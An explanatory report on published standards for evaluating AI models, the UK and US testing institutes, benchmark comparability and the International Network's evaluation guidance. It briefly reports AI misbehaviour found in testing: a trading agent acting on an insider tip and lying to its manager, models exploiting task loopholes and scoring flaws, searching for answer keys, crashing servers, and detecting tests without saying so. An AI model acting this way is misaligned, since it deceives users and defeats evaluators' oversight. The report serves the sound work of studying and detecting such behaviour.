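# Common Published Standards for Evaluating AI Models, and Evaluators Without Regulatory Powers

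## Evaluations, standards and the bodies that test AI models

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do or how it behaves. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them throughout development and usually publish some of the results at release. Government institutes run their own tests, mainly of abilities relevant to national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Non-profit groups, universities and private firms also test models. Buyers use the results to choose a product, and officials use them to judge whether a product is dangerous.

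Each tester usually picks its own questions, settings and scoring, so two published results for the same ability may not be comparable. The obvious remedy is a shared evaluation standard, a published document that sets out how evaluators should design, run or report their tests. But the public bodies that do much of this testing, especially the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cannot order a developer to follow one.

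### From test item to published score

A small, older example has most of the parts of an evaluation. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested a set of language models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over those two years (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

A test item is a question together with the answer that counts as correct. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which evaluators can use on many models. To get a score from a benchmark, evaluators must also decide how to word the instructions around each question, whether the model may search the web, and how many attempts it gets. Those choices, along with the items and the scoring, make up the protocol, the full procedure of one evaluation.

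The grader is the person or program that marks the answers. A few lines of code can grade multiple-choice questions, but written answers need a human expert or a second language model that compares each answer with a reference. In 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a forum of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. This guidance defines automated evaluations as repeatable tests that score each item without direct human judgement, often with a language model as the grader. Automated grading makes it cheap to mark thousands of answers, but it also adds a source of error, since a strict grader and a lenient one will give different scores to the same answers.

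If the questions are a random sample of possible microbiology questions, a score of 60% on 101 questions (about 61 correct answers) has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 101), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. The rise from 5% is therefore far too large to be due to chance, though chance could easily explain a five-point gap between two models on this test.

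The 5% is also odd, because a model guessing at random among four options would get about 25%. Either the questions called for written answers or the early models often failed to give a usable answer. Readers cannot tell which, because AISI kept the details of its methods confidential to stop anyone manipulating its tests.

A low score may also mean that the evaluator did not bring out the model's full ability. Trying to bring it out, with better instructions, extra tools or more attempts, is called elicitation. It matters most for dangerous abilities, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses a question scores zero on it even if it could have answered. In the same early research, AISI and the firm Faculty AI found that basic prompting broke a model's safeguards immediately, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

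Even a well-elicited score of 60% on exam questions does not show whether a novice with a chatbot could do harm that the same novice could not do alone. The questions therefore have doubtful construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. AISI treated question sets as a broad but shallow first look. For a closer look, it used red-teaming, in which experts probe a model and try to break its safeguards, and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with a model and what they can do with existing tools such as web search. It also tested agents, which are models that have tools and a goal and work semi-independently. The early comparisons with web search were mixed. Models and search engines mostly gave users the same level of information. In some cases the models were better at coaching users through a problem, but they were also wrong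 often enough that they might have set a novice back.

Some evaluations measure a model's tendencies rather than its abilities, so they have no correct answers. In one, AISI asked a model to give career advice to invented teenagers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents the figure fell to 13%, and the model mostly suggested becoming a historian.

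### Four things called a "standard"

People in this field use "standard" to mean a shared test, a procedure, a reporting format or a pass mark. They can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others, as the microbiology questions show.

Two laboratories that agree to use the same 101 questions have a shared test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports a larger scheme of this sort, in which NIST grades models on data that it holds itself. A test whose items developers cannot see is called a sequestered test. It guards against contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, which inflates the score. Sharing questions does not determine how laboratories ask them, and this can change the score. A model that answers any given question correctly on 60% of tries scores about 60% with one try per question, but about 94% (1 − 0.4³)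 if the laboratory counts a question as solved when at least one of three independent tries succeeds.

A standard procedure would set the number of tries and many other details of a test. The Network's guidance on automated evaluation deals with procedure, as does NIST's draft document on measuring uplift, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. However, a procedure does not determine what is tested. According to the AI Security Institute, members of the Network agree that evaluators need to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run an evaluation. Two evaluators could both follow that rule, but if one used school-level questions and the other used questions from a virology laboratory, their scores should not be compared.

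A reporting format is a more modest standard that lists the facts that must accompany a score: the model version, the tools it had, the number of tries, the grader and the margin of error. This does not make tests alike, but it lets readers see where they differ, which they could not do with AISI's 5% and 60% figures. However, if evaluators publish the test items so that others can check them, the items also become available to anyone training the next model.

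The pass mark is the score at which something has to happen, for instance that the developer adds safeguards or delays a release. No measurement supplies it. Whether 60% on microbiology questions is too high depends on who will use the model, on the safeguards around it and on how much risk a society will accept. And a pass mark without an agreed procedure is easy to meet. For a dangerous ability a low score is the good result, so a developer can pass by eliciting badly. (On a benchmark that helps to sell the model, the temptation runs the other way.)

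According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a single agency, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, runs cars with dummies in them into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and prescribes national safety standards. No body does the equivalent for AI models in Britain or the United States.

### Regulators and non-regulatory evaluators

A regulator has legal powers over the companies in its field, such as the power to demand information, require changes to a product, penalise a company, or block a sale or release. A non-regulatory evaluator tests models without any such power over their developers. It can be public or private, so a government department can test models without being a regulator. A third-party evaluator is any evaluator that is neither the developer nor the buyer of the model. AISI is both a third-party and a non-regulatory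 evaluator, while a regulator that ran its own tests would be only a third-party evaluator.

AISI has lacked these powers by design. The British government launched it in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented to Parliament, said that developers might do their own safety research, but that there was "no common standard in quality or consistency". Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. AISI was to provide tests free of commercial pressure, including national security tests that only a state could run because they draw on very sensitive knowledge.

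According to the same paper, AISI "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. The paper's definition of an evaluation excludes pass/fail tests and conditions for deployment. At the same time, the government promised to support more standardisation of evaluation practice.

Three months later AISI extended the complaint about missing standards to the whole field, including its own work, saying that safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice". It described itself as a secondary check. It gave developers feedback but did not guarantee its accuracy. Because it could not test every released model, it chose which ones to test by their estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training.

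There is a good case for AISI's limited role. The department conceded that evaluations might not find the limits of a system's abilities, and a safety certificate based on such tests would mislead people. It also argued that governments could not regulate AI well until they understood it better, which is a reason to evaluate models before regulating them. But developers are free to ignore findings they dislike, and AISI cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. For that reason, the founding paper relied on pledges of access that leading companies had made to the Prime Minister's earlier AI taskforce.

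This arrangement has lasted through several governments. In October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million for AISI, partly to develop technical standards, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies, but did not require them, to be transparent and to work with AISI on new standards (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. It had earlier reported a lack of standards and is now helping to write them, but it still has no power to enforce them.

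### Who does the testing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a taxpayer-funded directorate of the UK's science department. It took its present name on 14 February 2025, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It had two dozen researchers in early 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. They study risks to national security and public safety, including hacking, as well as persuasion and the strength of safeguards. In one recent comparison, AISI found that two leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier.

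Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The latest change came after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The evaluations that made the centre known carry its earlier acronym, CAISI.

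CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards, and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also assesses foreign models, and its remit includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. AISI's founding paper includes no similar task. CAISI has no permanent head, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's according to ABC News. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed. It still issues guidance, such as the uplift draft.

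CAISI's independence is also in question. Two former officials said in November that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect the move to give the centre prominence and perhaps money. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

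AISI and CAISI both take part in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which governments set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The members have shifted the Network's focus towards the science of measurement, and it mainly produces joint guidance and lists of open questions.

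Outside government, a few specialist groups do much of the best-known work. METR, a donation-funded non-profit in Berkeley, tests how far models can act on their own, including whether they could copy themselves. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* singles out this speciality. For the 2023 summit, METR showed an AI agent that planned a phishing attack on a volunteer student and researched the target well, but failed to finish setting up the email account it needed. Apollo Research, a London start-up that began on philanthropic grants, tests models for deception. In its summit demonstration, a model managing a simulated share portfolio acted on an insider tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager, though AISI cautioned that a single staged example could not show how often models would do this in real use. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group funded mainly by grants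 and some commissioned work, runs benchmarks and tracks how quickly models improve on them.

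## Why scores from different sources are hard to compare

A score depends on the test protocol as well as on the model. Developers choose their own protocols and decide which results to publish, so readers usually cannot tell how much of the gap between two published scores comes from the models and how much from the testing. The case for a common public standard is that it would let readers tell, either by having everyone test in the same way or by having everyone say how they tested.

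Some developers have bent the rules, but scores would be about as hard to compare if developers were all honest but used different protocols.

### One benchmark, three scores

The company Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. In 2023, users noticed that its top model, Meta's LLaMA, scored far lower on the MMLU benchmark there than in Meta's own paper. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The leaderboard team put the questions through three public programs: the original code from MMLU's creators at Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit EleutherAI. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the results, some of which are below as percentages of correct answers.

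| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The programs worded the questions slightly differently. One left out the line that named the subject, for example. The more important difference was how each program determined which answer the model had given. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The original code took the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM took the most probable next piece of text, whatever it was. If that was the word "Zygote", the model got the question wrong, even if it had ranked the correct letter above the other three. The Harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each with its letter and the text after it.

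Meta's published score for LLaMA-65B was about 11 points higher than the leaderboard's score for its rival Falcon-40B. LLaMA-65B led by 8 points when both models were scored with the original code, but Falcon-40B led by 4 when both were scored with the Harness. No fixed correction would have made the scores comparable, because switching from the original code to the Harness lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points and Falcon-40B's by 3, while raising GPT-NeoX-20B's by 7.

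Contributors to the Harness soon rewrote its MMLU code to match the original. The scores then agreed, but Hugging Face found no clear best method. The original method, which compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters, gives stronger models higher scores than the old Harness method did, but it may help weak models too much, since they might not have produced a letter at all. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies that sell closed models do not always provide. A year later, developers were still reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). The Stanford group responded by creating a leaderboard that used one simple set of prompts and publishing every prompt and answer.

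### Does the protocol still matter?

Scores also differed in 2026 with newer versions of the same software. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the same nominal settings in the Harness, HELM and AISI's evaluation software, Inspect. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the model scored 46.0% with the Harness, 61.7% with HELM and 67.7% with Inspect. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it scored 91.0% with HELM and 68.3% with Inspect. Each program drew its own 300 questions, but chance differences between samples of that size would rarely exceed a few points. As in 2023, the programs differed in what they counted as the model's answer.

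Li and colleagues also compared three small models on XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. They varied the prompt, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the model's output and the scoring method, in 48 combinations. These produced all six possible rankings of the three models, or five when the most random setting was left out. An evaluator could therefore pick a winner first and then find a defensible protocol that supports the choice. Larger models' scores may vary less on some tests. In a smaller version of the experiment with larger models from two of the families, the spread almost disappeared on XSTest but stayed large on TruthfulQA and BBQ.

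The problem may be minor for simple question sets and current models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a trial on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, in which different prompts and randomness settings gave one model average scores between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, that range could be due to chance.

An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and keeps track of its work. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The computer the agent works on can also affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.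 The company kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and changed only the computing resources. Scores were 6 points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest, partly because there were fewer crashes and partly because some methods work only when memory is plentiful. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard software packages. Under a tight limit, the machine ran out of memory before they started writing the solution, while a model that did the mathematics from scratch could still finish.

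Scores also depend on the token budget and on what counts as a success. When AISI raised the limit in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). According to the same document, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited loopholes in some tasks, and when METR stopped counting those as successes, its estimate from the same runs fell to about 6 hours.

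When a language model grades the answers, the grader adds variation to the scores. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 runs of the same set-up gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because of the grader. In *CARE-MH* (2026), newer graders gave lower marks than older ones to the same answers.

### What developers choose to run and report

Developers rarely keep their protocols fixed, even on a single benchmark. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems and gave the model a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 without that tool. It averaged Claude Opus 4.6's score over 25 trials and Opus 4.7's over five. For a long time, OpenAI ran only 477 of the problems because it had trouble running the rest on its own systems.

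Some of these changes do little harm, such as averaging over more trials, which makes a score more precise without pushing it up or down. Missing problems do more harm. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477 problems, or 70%. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 67%, if it failed the other 23, to 71%, if it solved them all, so a two-point lead over a model tested on all 500 doesn't show which is better. The reasons for such changes can be mundane, as when a technical fault spoils three of ten planned trials in the rush before a launch and the company reports the other seven.

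Developers also choose which benchmarks to show. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists all 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were each mentioned by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one model's announcement. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers also disagreed about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench's creators built it to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others called it a test of reasoning or of work as an agent. None of the benchmarks tested safety or bias. Developers usually put those results in longer technical reports, which the study did not examine.

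A developer can also select among models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, the published scores did not all come from the same model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* documents a related practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. A handful of developers could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score, and one tested 27. Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, the highest score would on average have been about two standard errors above their true level, by chance alone.

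Outright inflation of scores looks uncommon, however. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond on one leading model from each of eight developers, and all eight results matched the figures that the developers had published or endorsed, within the margin of error. GPT-5, for example, had a published score of 85.7% and got 84.5% in Epoch's run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models do better on benchmarks that leading developers report than on others, and found no statistically significant difference. That test compared only 9 benchmarks with 10, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Epoch's result is more convincing, but it concerns a benchmark that is simple to run, and it cannot detect whether developers report only the benchmarks on which their models do well. A stronger complaint than inflation is that accurate scores come from different tests.

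### What readers would need to know

Readers could allow for these differences if developers described them fully. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how three of the most detailed company reports of spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, described their chemical and biological tests. They checked these descriptions against a list of 23 items that an outside reviewer would want. Seven items, including a sample question and a full account of elicitation, appeared in none of the reports.

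Small omissions changed the meaning of the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, in a version with one correct option per question. A reader of the report would have thought that o3 was no better at this than o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct option. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, though some of the questions had also changed. Nobody had broken a rule, since OpenAI had said which version it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

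According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, companies seldom show whether their elicitation was adequate, and some withhold tools the model would need. Independent checks are also scarce. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs they catalogued.

Outsiders can rerun some tests, as Epoch AI does, but not private ones such as the 33 questions on biological weapons that Anthropic used for Claude 4. Unlike developers, many outside evaluators reach open models through commercial hosting services, and Epoch found that some of these services cut answers short or returned errors, which lowered scores. For these reasons, Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points on an agent benchmark until the set-ups are known to match.

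One proposed stopgap is for the companies to agree on shared methods for running open benchmarks, apply them to both current and retired models, and sign a joint report of the results. In the longer run, independent organisations would run every evaluation that appears in a release, and companies would give them the model at least a week beforehand. Retesting old models is the most useful part of the joint report, because without it a new method only adds another set of scores that can't be compared with the earlier ones. When METR changed its tasks and software, it announced the change and retested models under the new set-up. Under the joint report, however, the companies would still be testing their own models, and a company with flattering scores has little reason to join. Supporters of the proposal hope that once one company accepts independent testing, the others will look evasive if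 they refuse.

A public reporting format would have to cover more than settings. Li and colleagues used the same nominal settings in all three programs and still got scores 22 points apart, because each program fixes some details that the user cannot see or change. To reproduce a score, readers also need the name and version of the software, and preferably the code itself.

### Objections to a common standard

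Most objections to common standards have more force against a shared test, which fixes the questions and the procedure, than against shared reporting.

The most common objection to a shared standard is that the science is too young. Methods change every few months, and a standard written today could require evaluators to repeat today's mistakes. The AI Security Institute gave this reason in its early days for not treating independent evaluations as safety certificates, though it still thought they were worth doing. It was also unsure how much elicitation to do for each model when time was short.

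Certification requires a pass mark and a trustworthy link between scores and harm, but evaluators can report which tools a model had, or how many attempts, without either. The immaturity of evaluation is even a reason to keep fuller records, since nobody yet knows which settings will prove important. A reporting form drawn up in 2023 would probably have left out memory limits, so a standard should call for complete configuration files and logs as well as answers to a fixed list of questions. Immaturity is a stronger objection to shared tests, though how strong depends on what the tests measure. Evaluators have years of experience with multiple-choice questions but much less with tests of whether a model tends to deceive or disobey. OpenAI leaves such tests out of its recommendations because it is unclear how the choice of scaffold affects them.

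A standard could also entrench a poor measure, because companies and governments with years of results on a benchmark have a reason to keep using it even if it is flawed. Flawed benchmarks already stay in use without any official standard. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in that year's announcements came after the report, according to Baack and colleagues.

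The remedy is for someone to take responsibility for the standard and revise it under numbered versions. Terminal-Bench has reached version 4.0, in which its maintainers repaired faulty tasks, removed those that had become too easy, and reset the time and memory limits using Anthropic's method. After a revision, old models have to be retested before their scores can be compared with new ones. A small team can revise a benchmark quickly, but a text that ten governments have to agree on may take much longer. This objection mostly doesn't apply to shared reporting, because the same form can describe a good test or a bad one, and a clear description makes a bad test easier to spot.

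Testing every model with a single protocol may also understate what some of them can do. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises with a scaffold that condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. A standard scaffold without that feature would have made the model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it was. Any scaffold will suit some models better than others. OpenAI suggests its own open-source program, Codex CLI, as a possible common scaffold for coding tests, but models that OpenAI developed to work with Codex might well have an advantage.

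The objection shows that one number cannot serve every purpose, but evaluators can still use shared tests. To compare models, they can hold the scaffold and budget fixed and accept that some models will perform below their best. To find out how dangerous a model could be, they should use the strongest set-up that a capable user might build. They can also run both tests and publish both scores. The objection does not apply to reporting rules that require evaluators to state which of these two purposes a score serves.

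Finally, common standards add work, even if they cover only reporting. A large company can assign staff to forms and repeated runs more easily than a start-up or a university group can. Reuel and colleagues note that manual checklists duplicate work and that few evaluators have adopted them. Much of this work is avoidable, because evaluation software already holds most of the settings and could export them automatically. A common format would also save work for small evaluators, who now spend much of their time trying to reproduce other people's scores.

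Shared tests cost more, especially when they involve agents, large token budgets or human experts. Even on GPQA Diamond, which is cheap to run, Epoch AI saved money in one experiment by averaging four runs instead of the usual 8 to 32. A standard that required every developer to run a long hacking exercise many times would favour the richest developers. A standard could instead reserve the expensive tests for the most capable models, which mostly come from companies that can afford them. Or a public body could run the tests itself, as NIST plans to do, and a small developer would only have to supply the model.

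## What the published standards tell an evaluator to do

Evaluators already have a common procedure for simple tests. The main guide is *Best Practice*, a 20-page document on automated evaluations that the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, who often begin with such tests, and it covers only the use of existing benchmarks.

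Suppose a paint manufacturer wants to give its research chemists an AI model and hires a small testing firm to find out how well the model answers graduate-level chemistry questions.

### Deciding what to measure

Before it looks at any questions, the firm writes down why it is running the test. Its client wants to know how well the model will answer chemists' everyday queries, so typical performance matters most. A government worried about poisons would need different questions and care more about the model's best performance.

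Next, the firm defines the ability it wants to measure, which the Network calls the measurement construct. "Knows chemistry" is too vague. "Answers questions from first-year graduate courses in organic, physical and analytical chemistry, without looking anything up" is better, though the firm should point out that this definition leaves out laboratory skill. The firm should also separate abilities that a single score would mix together. If a question shows a molecule as a drawing, a wrong answer may mean that the model doesn't know the chemistry or that it can't read the drawing.

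The firm then has to argue for construct validity by explaining why a score on these questions is evidence that the model can help paint chemists. The Network asks for reasons and sets no numerical threshold. The firm should connect the tasks to its definition, compare the test with similar ones, and admit the test's weaknesses. Multiple-choice questions would be an obvious weakness, since a model may recognise an answer it could not have produced, and working chemists don't give it a list of answers to choose from. A human baseline also helps, because a score of 60% is more impressive if doctoral students get 40% than if they get 90%.

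The firm chooses a benchmark only after that. It surveys the public ones, some of which are included in testing software such as AISI's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot. For each candidate, it checks the difficulty, the number and variety of questions, the grading method and the risk of contamination. If every leading model scores close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer separate good models from better ones. The Network also advises evaluators to read some of the questions. This is tedious but worthwhile, since FutureHouse found wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

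Say the firm settles on a benchmark of 200 questions that need short written answers, with published scores from doctoral students.

### Writing the protocol and tuning it

The protocol specifies the wording of the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring. The Network wants the protocol to support comparisons between models, resemble real use and stay within budget. If the paint chemists will have a plain chat window with no web search, the firm should test the model that way.

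A program that grades written answers by exact match would reject "isopropyl alcohol" when the answer key has "propan-2-ol", although they are the same substance. A second language model can recognise the match but also makes mistakes, so the firm has to compare the model's marks with a human chemist's on a sample of answers. The Network treats automated grading as a choice that evaluators should justify, because it can lead them to pick questions that are easy to mark over questions that test the ability they care about.

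Then comes elicitation. The firm tries clearer instructions, different answer formats and more reasoning effort, and records each change and its effect. This can go wrong in an unobvious way. Someone who tries 30 prompts on the same questions and reports the best score has partly selected for luck. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and its remedy is to divide the questions into three sets that don't overlap:

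- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for getting a feel for the model's behaviour
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the total, for trying out prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator leaves alone until the tuning is finished.

With 200 questions, the firm might use 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score. Keeping the final 50 separate prevents tuning on them from inflating the score, but scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. If the model gets 80% of the 50 questions right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. With the same score on all 200, it would run from about 74% to 85%. The Network says that the percentages used to split the questions are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more, so an evaluator with thousands of questions could set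 aside a much smaller share for tuning. The firm could also fix a sensible prompt in advance and use all 200 questions for the score, but the model might then lose marks for misunderstanding an instruction that the firm could have improved.

Some settings, such as temperature, need a written justification. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's answers, though answers can vary even at zero because of how providers batch requests. The firm should also name the company hosting the model, since hosts may run the same model with different limits or at lower numerical precision. Another choice is how to treat the model's safeguards. If the model refuses a question about toxic organophosphates, the firm can reasonably count that as a failure, because the client's chemists would get the same refusal. An evaluator who wanted to know what the model could do for a malicious user would try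 to bypass the refusal and would report how.

The firm must also decide how to combine the results of repeated tries. A chemist normally asks once, so the average over all tries is the right measure here. Counting a question as solved if any of several tries succeeds would instead measure whether the model can get it right at least once when asked repeatedly.

### Running and debugging the test

The advice on code is ordinary good software practice. Evaluators should split the program into separately replaceable parts, document it and number its versions. Under the Network's suggested numbering scheme, a bug fix turns version 1.0.0 into 1.0.1, an addition makes it 1.1.0, and a significant design change makes it 2.0.0. Version numbers let a reader trace a score to the exact test that produced it.

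The firm starts with a few questions, checks that the answers and grades look sensible, and alternates between small and larger runs until it trusts the set-up. It keeps the full logs of the model and the grader, and labels each run so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for the final one.

Reading the logs is the main way to find mistakes. A model may score low because the grader could not read the format of its answers, or high because it cheated. NIST staff have caught models searching the internet for answers to hacking exercises, and crashing a server when the task was to exploit a particular weakness in it. They distinguish solution contamination, in which a model gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the scoring. If the paint company's model had web access during the test, it might find the benchmark's answer key.

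Evaluators use models to search for suspicious transcripts because there are thousands, too many for people to read. In a tool that NIST (2025) describes, three models review each transcript and give a justification and a confidence score from 1 to 10 for anything they flag. Evaluators then have to check a sample of the flags by hand. The Network also asks evaluators to report any sign that the tested model detected the test, and warns that a model may do so without mentioning it.

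As a debugging check for a faulty copy of the model, evaluators should compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. A match is more informative than a difference, because developers often use different protocols and a difference may come from the protocol rather than a faulty copy.

All of this is a lot of work for a small firm, and the Network concedes it does not know which steps evaluators should put first when money is short. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute, INESIA, has begun to address this by advising evaluators to work out which results would change someone's decision, run light tests, and go deeper only where those tests find something. The paint company might need only a rough score if it has already ruled out every other model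 on price.

### NIST's draft and its critics

Much of the Network's guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and refers readers to it for detail. NIST released it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft's first two parts, on choosing and running tests, largely overlap with the Network's guide, but the third, on analysing and reporting results, goes further than the guide does.

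Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, explains that third part in detail. It recommends that evaluators account for two sources of chance variation: a model may answer the same question differently on another try, and another set of questions might have been easier or harder. The difference matters in the paint company's test. Suppose the model always answers 70% of the questions correctly, always fails on 10%, and has an even chance on the other 20%, for a true average of 80%. The variance between questions is 0.7 × 1² + 0.2 × 0.5² − 0.8² = 0.11, and the average variance between tries at the same question is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

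With 50 questions and one try at each, the standard error is √((0.11 + 0.05) / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. Ten tries at each question shrink only the second term, and the standard error falls to 4.8 points. Asking 200 questions once shrinks both terms and brings it down to 2.8 points, with 200 answers to grade instead of 500. A firm with a fixed budget should therefore usually buy more questions before more tries. (A later NIST report, AI 800-3, proposes statistical models for this kind of analysis.)

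The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions alongside the average. It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and says evaluators should qualify their claims. For example, the testing firm could say that the model correctly answered about 80% of a certain kind of short question, with a stated margin of error, but not that the model "has graduate-level chemistry knowledge".

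Researchers at Princeton University thought the draft's main omission was reliability. Two models can both average 80% on chemistry questions when one always fails on spectroscopy and the other fails on a different fifth of the questions each time. Chemists can learn not to ask the first model about spectroscopy, but they can't predict which questions the second will get wrong. The group had measured 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. It wants evaluators to run every task several times, reword the instructions, and ask the model how confident it is.

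The researchers call these findings preliminary. The findings come from a few benchmarks for agents, so they may not carry over to chemistry questions. Part of the proposal would take evaluators almost no extra work, because anyone who already runs several tries per question has the data to show whether the failures are always the same ones. Measuring confidence is harder, because when the answer key is wrong, a model that is sure of the correct answer is marked wrong and also looks overconfident.

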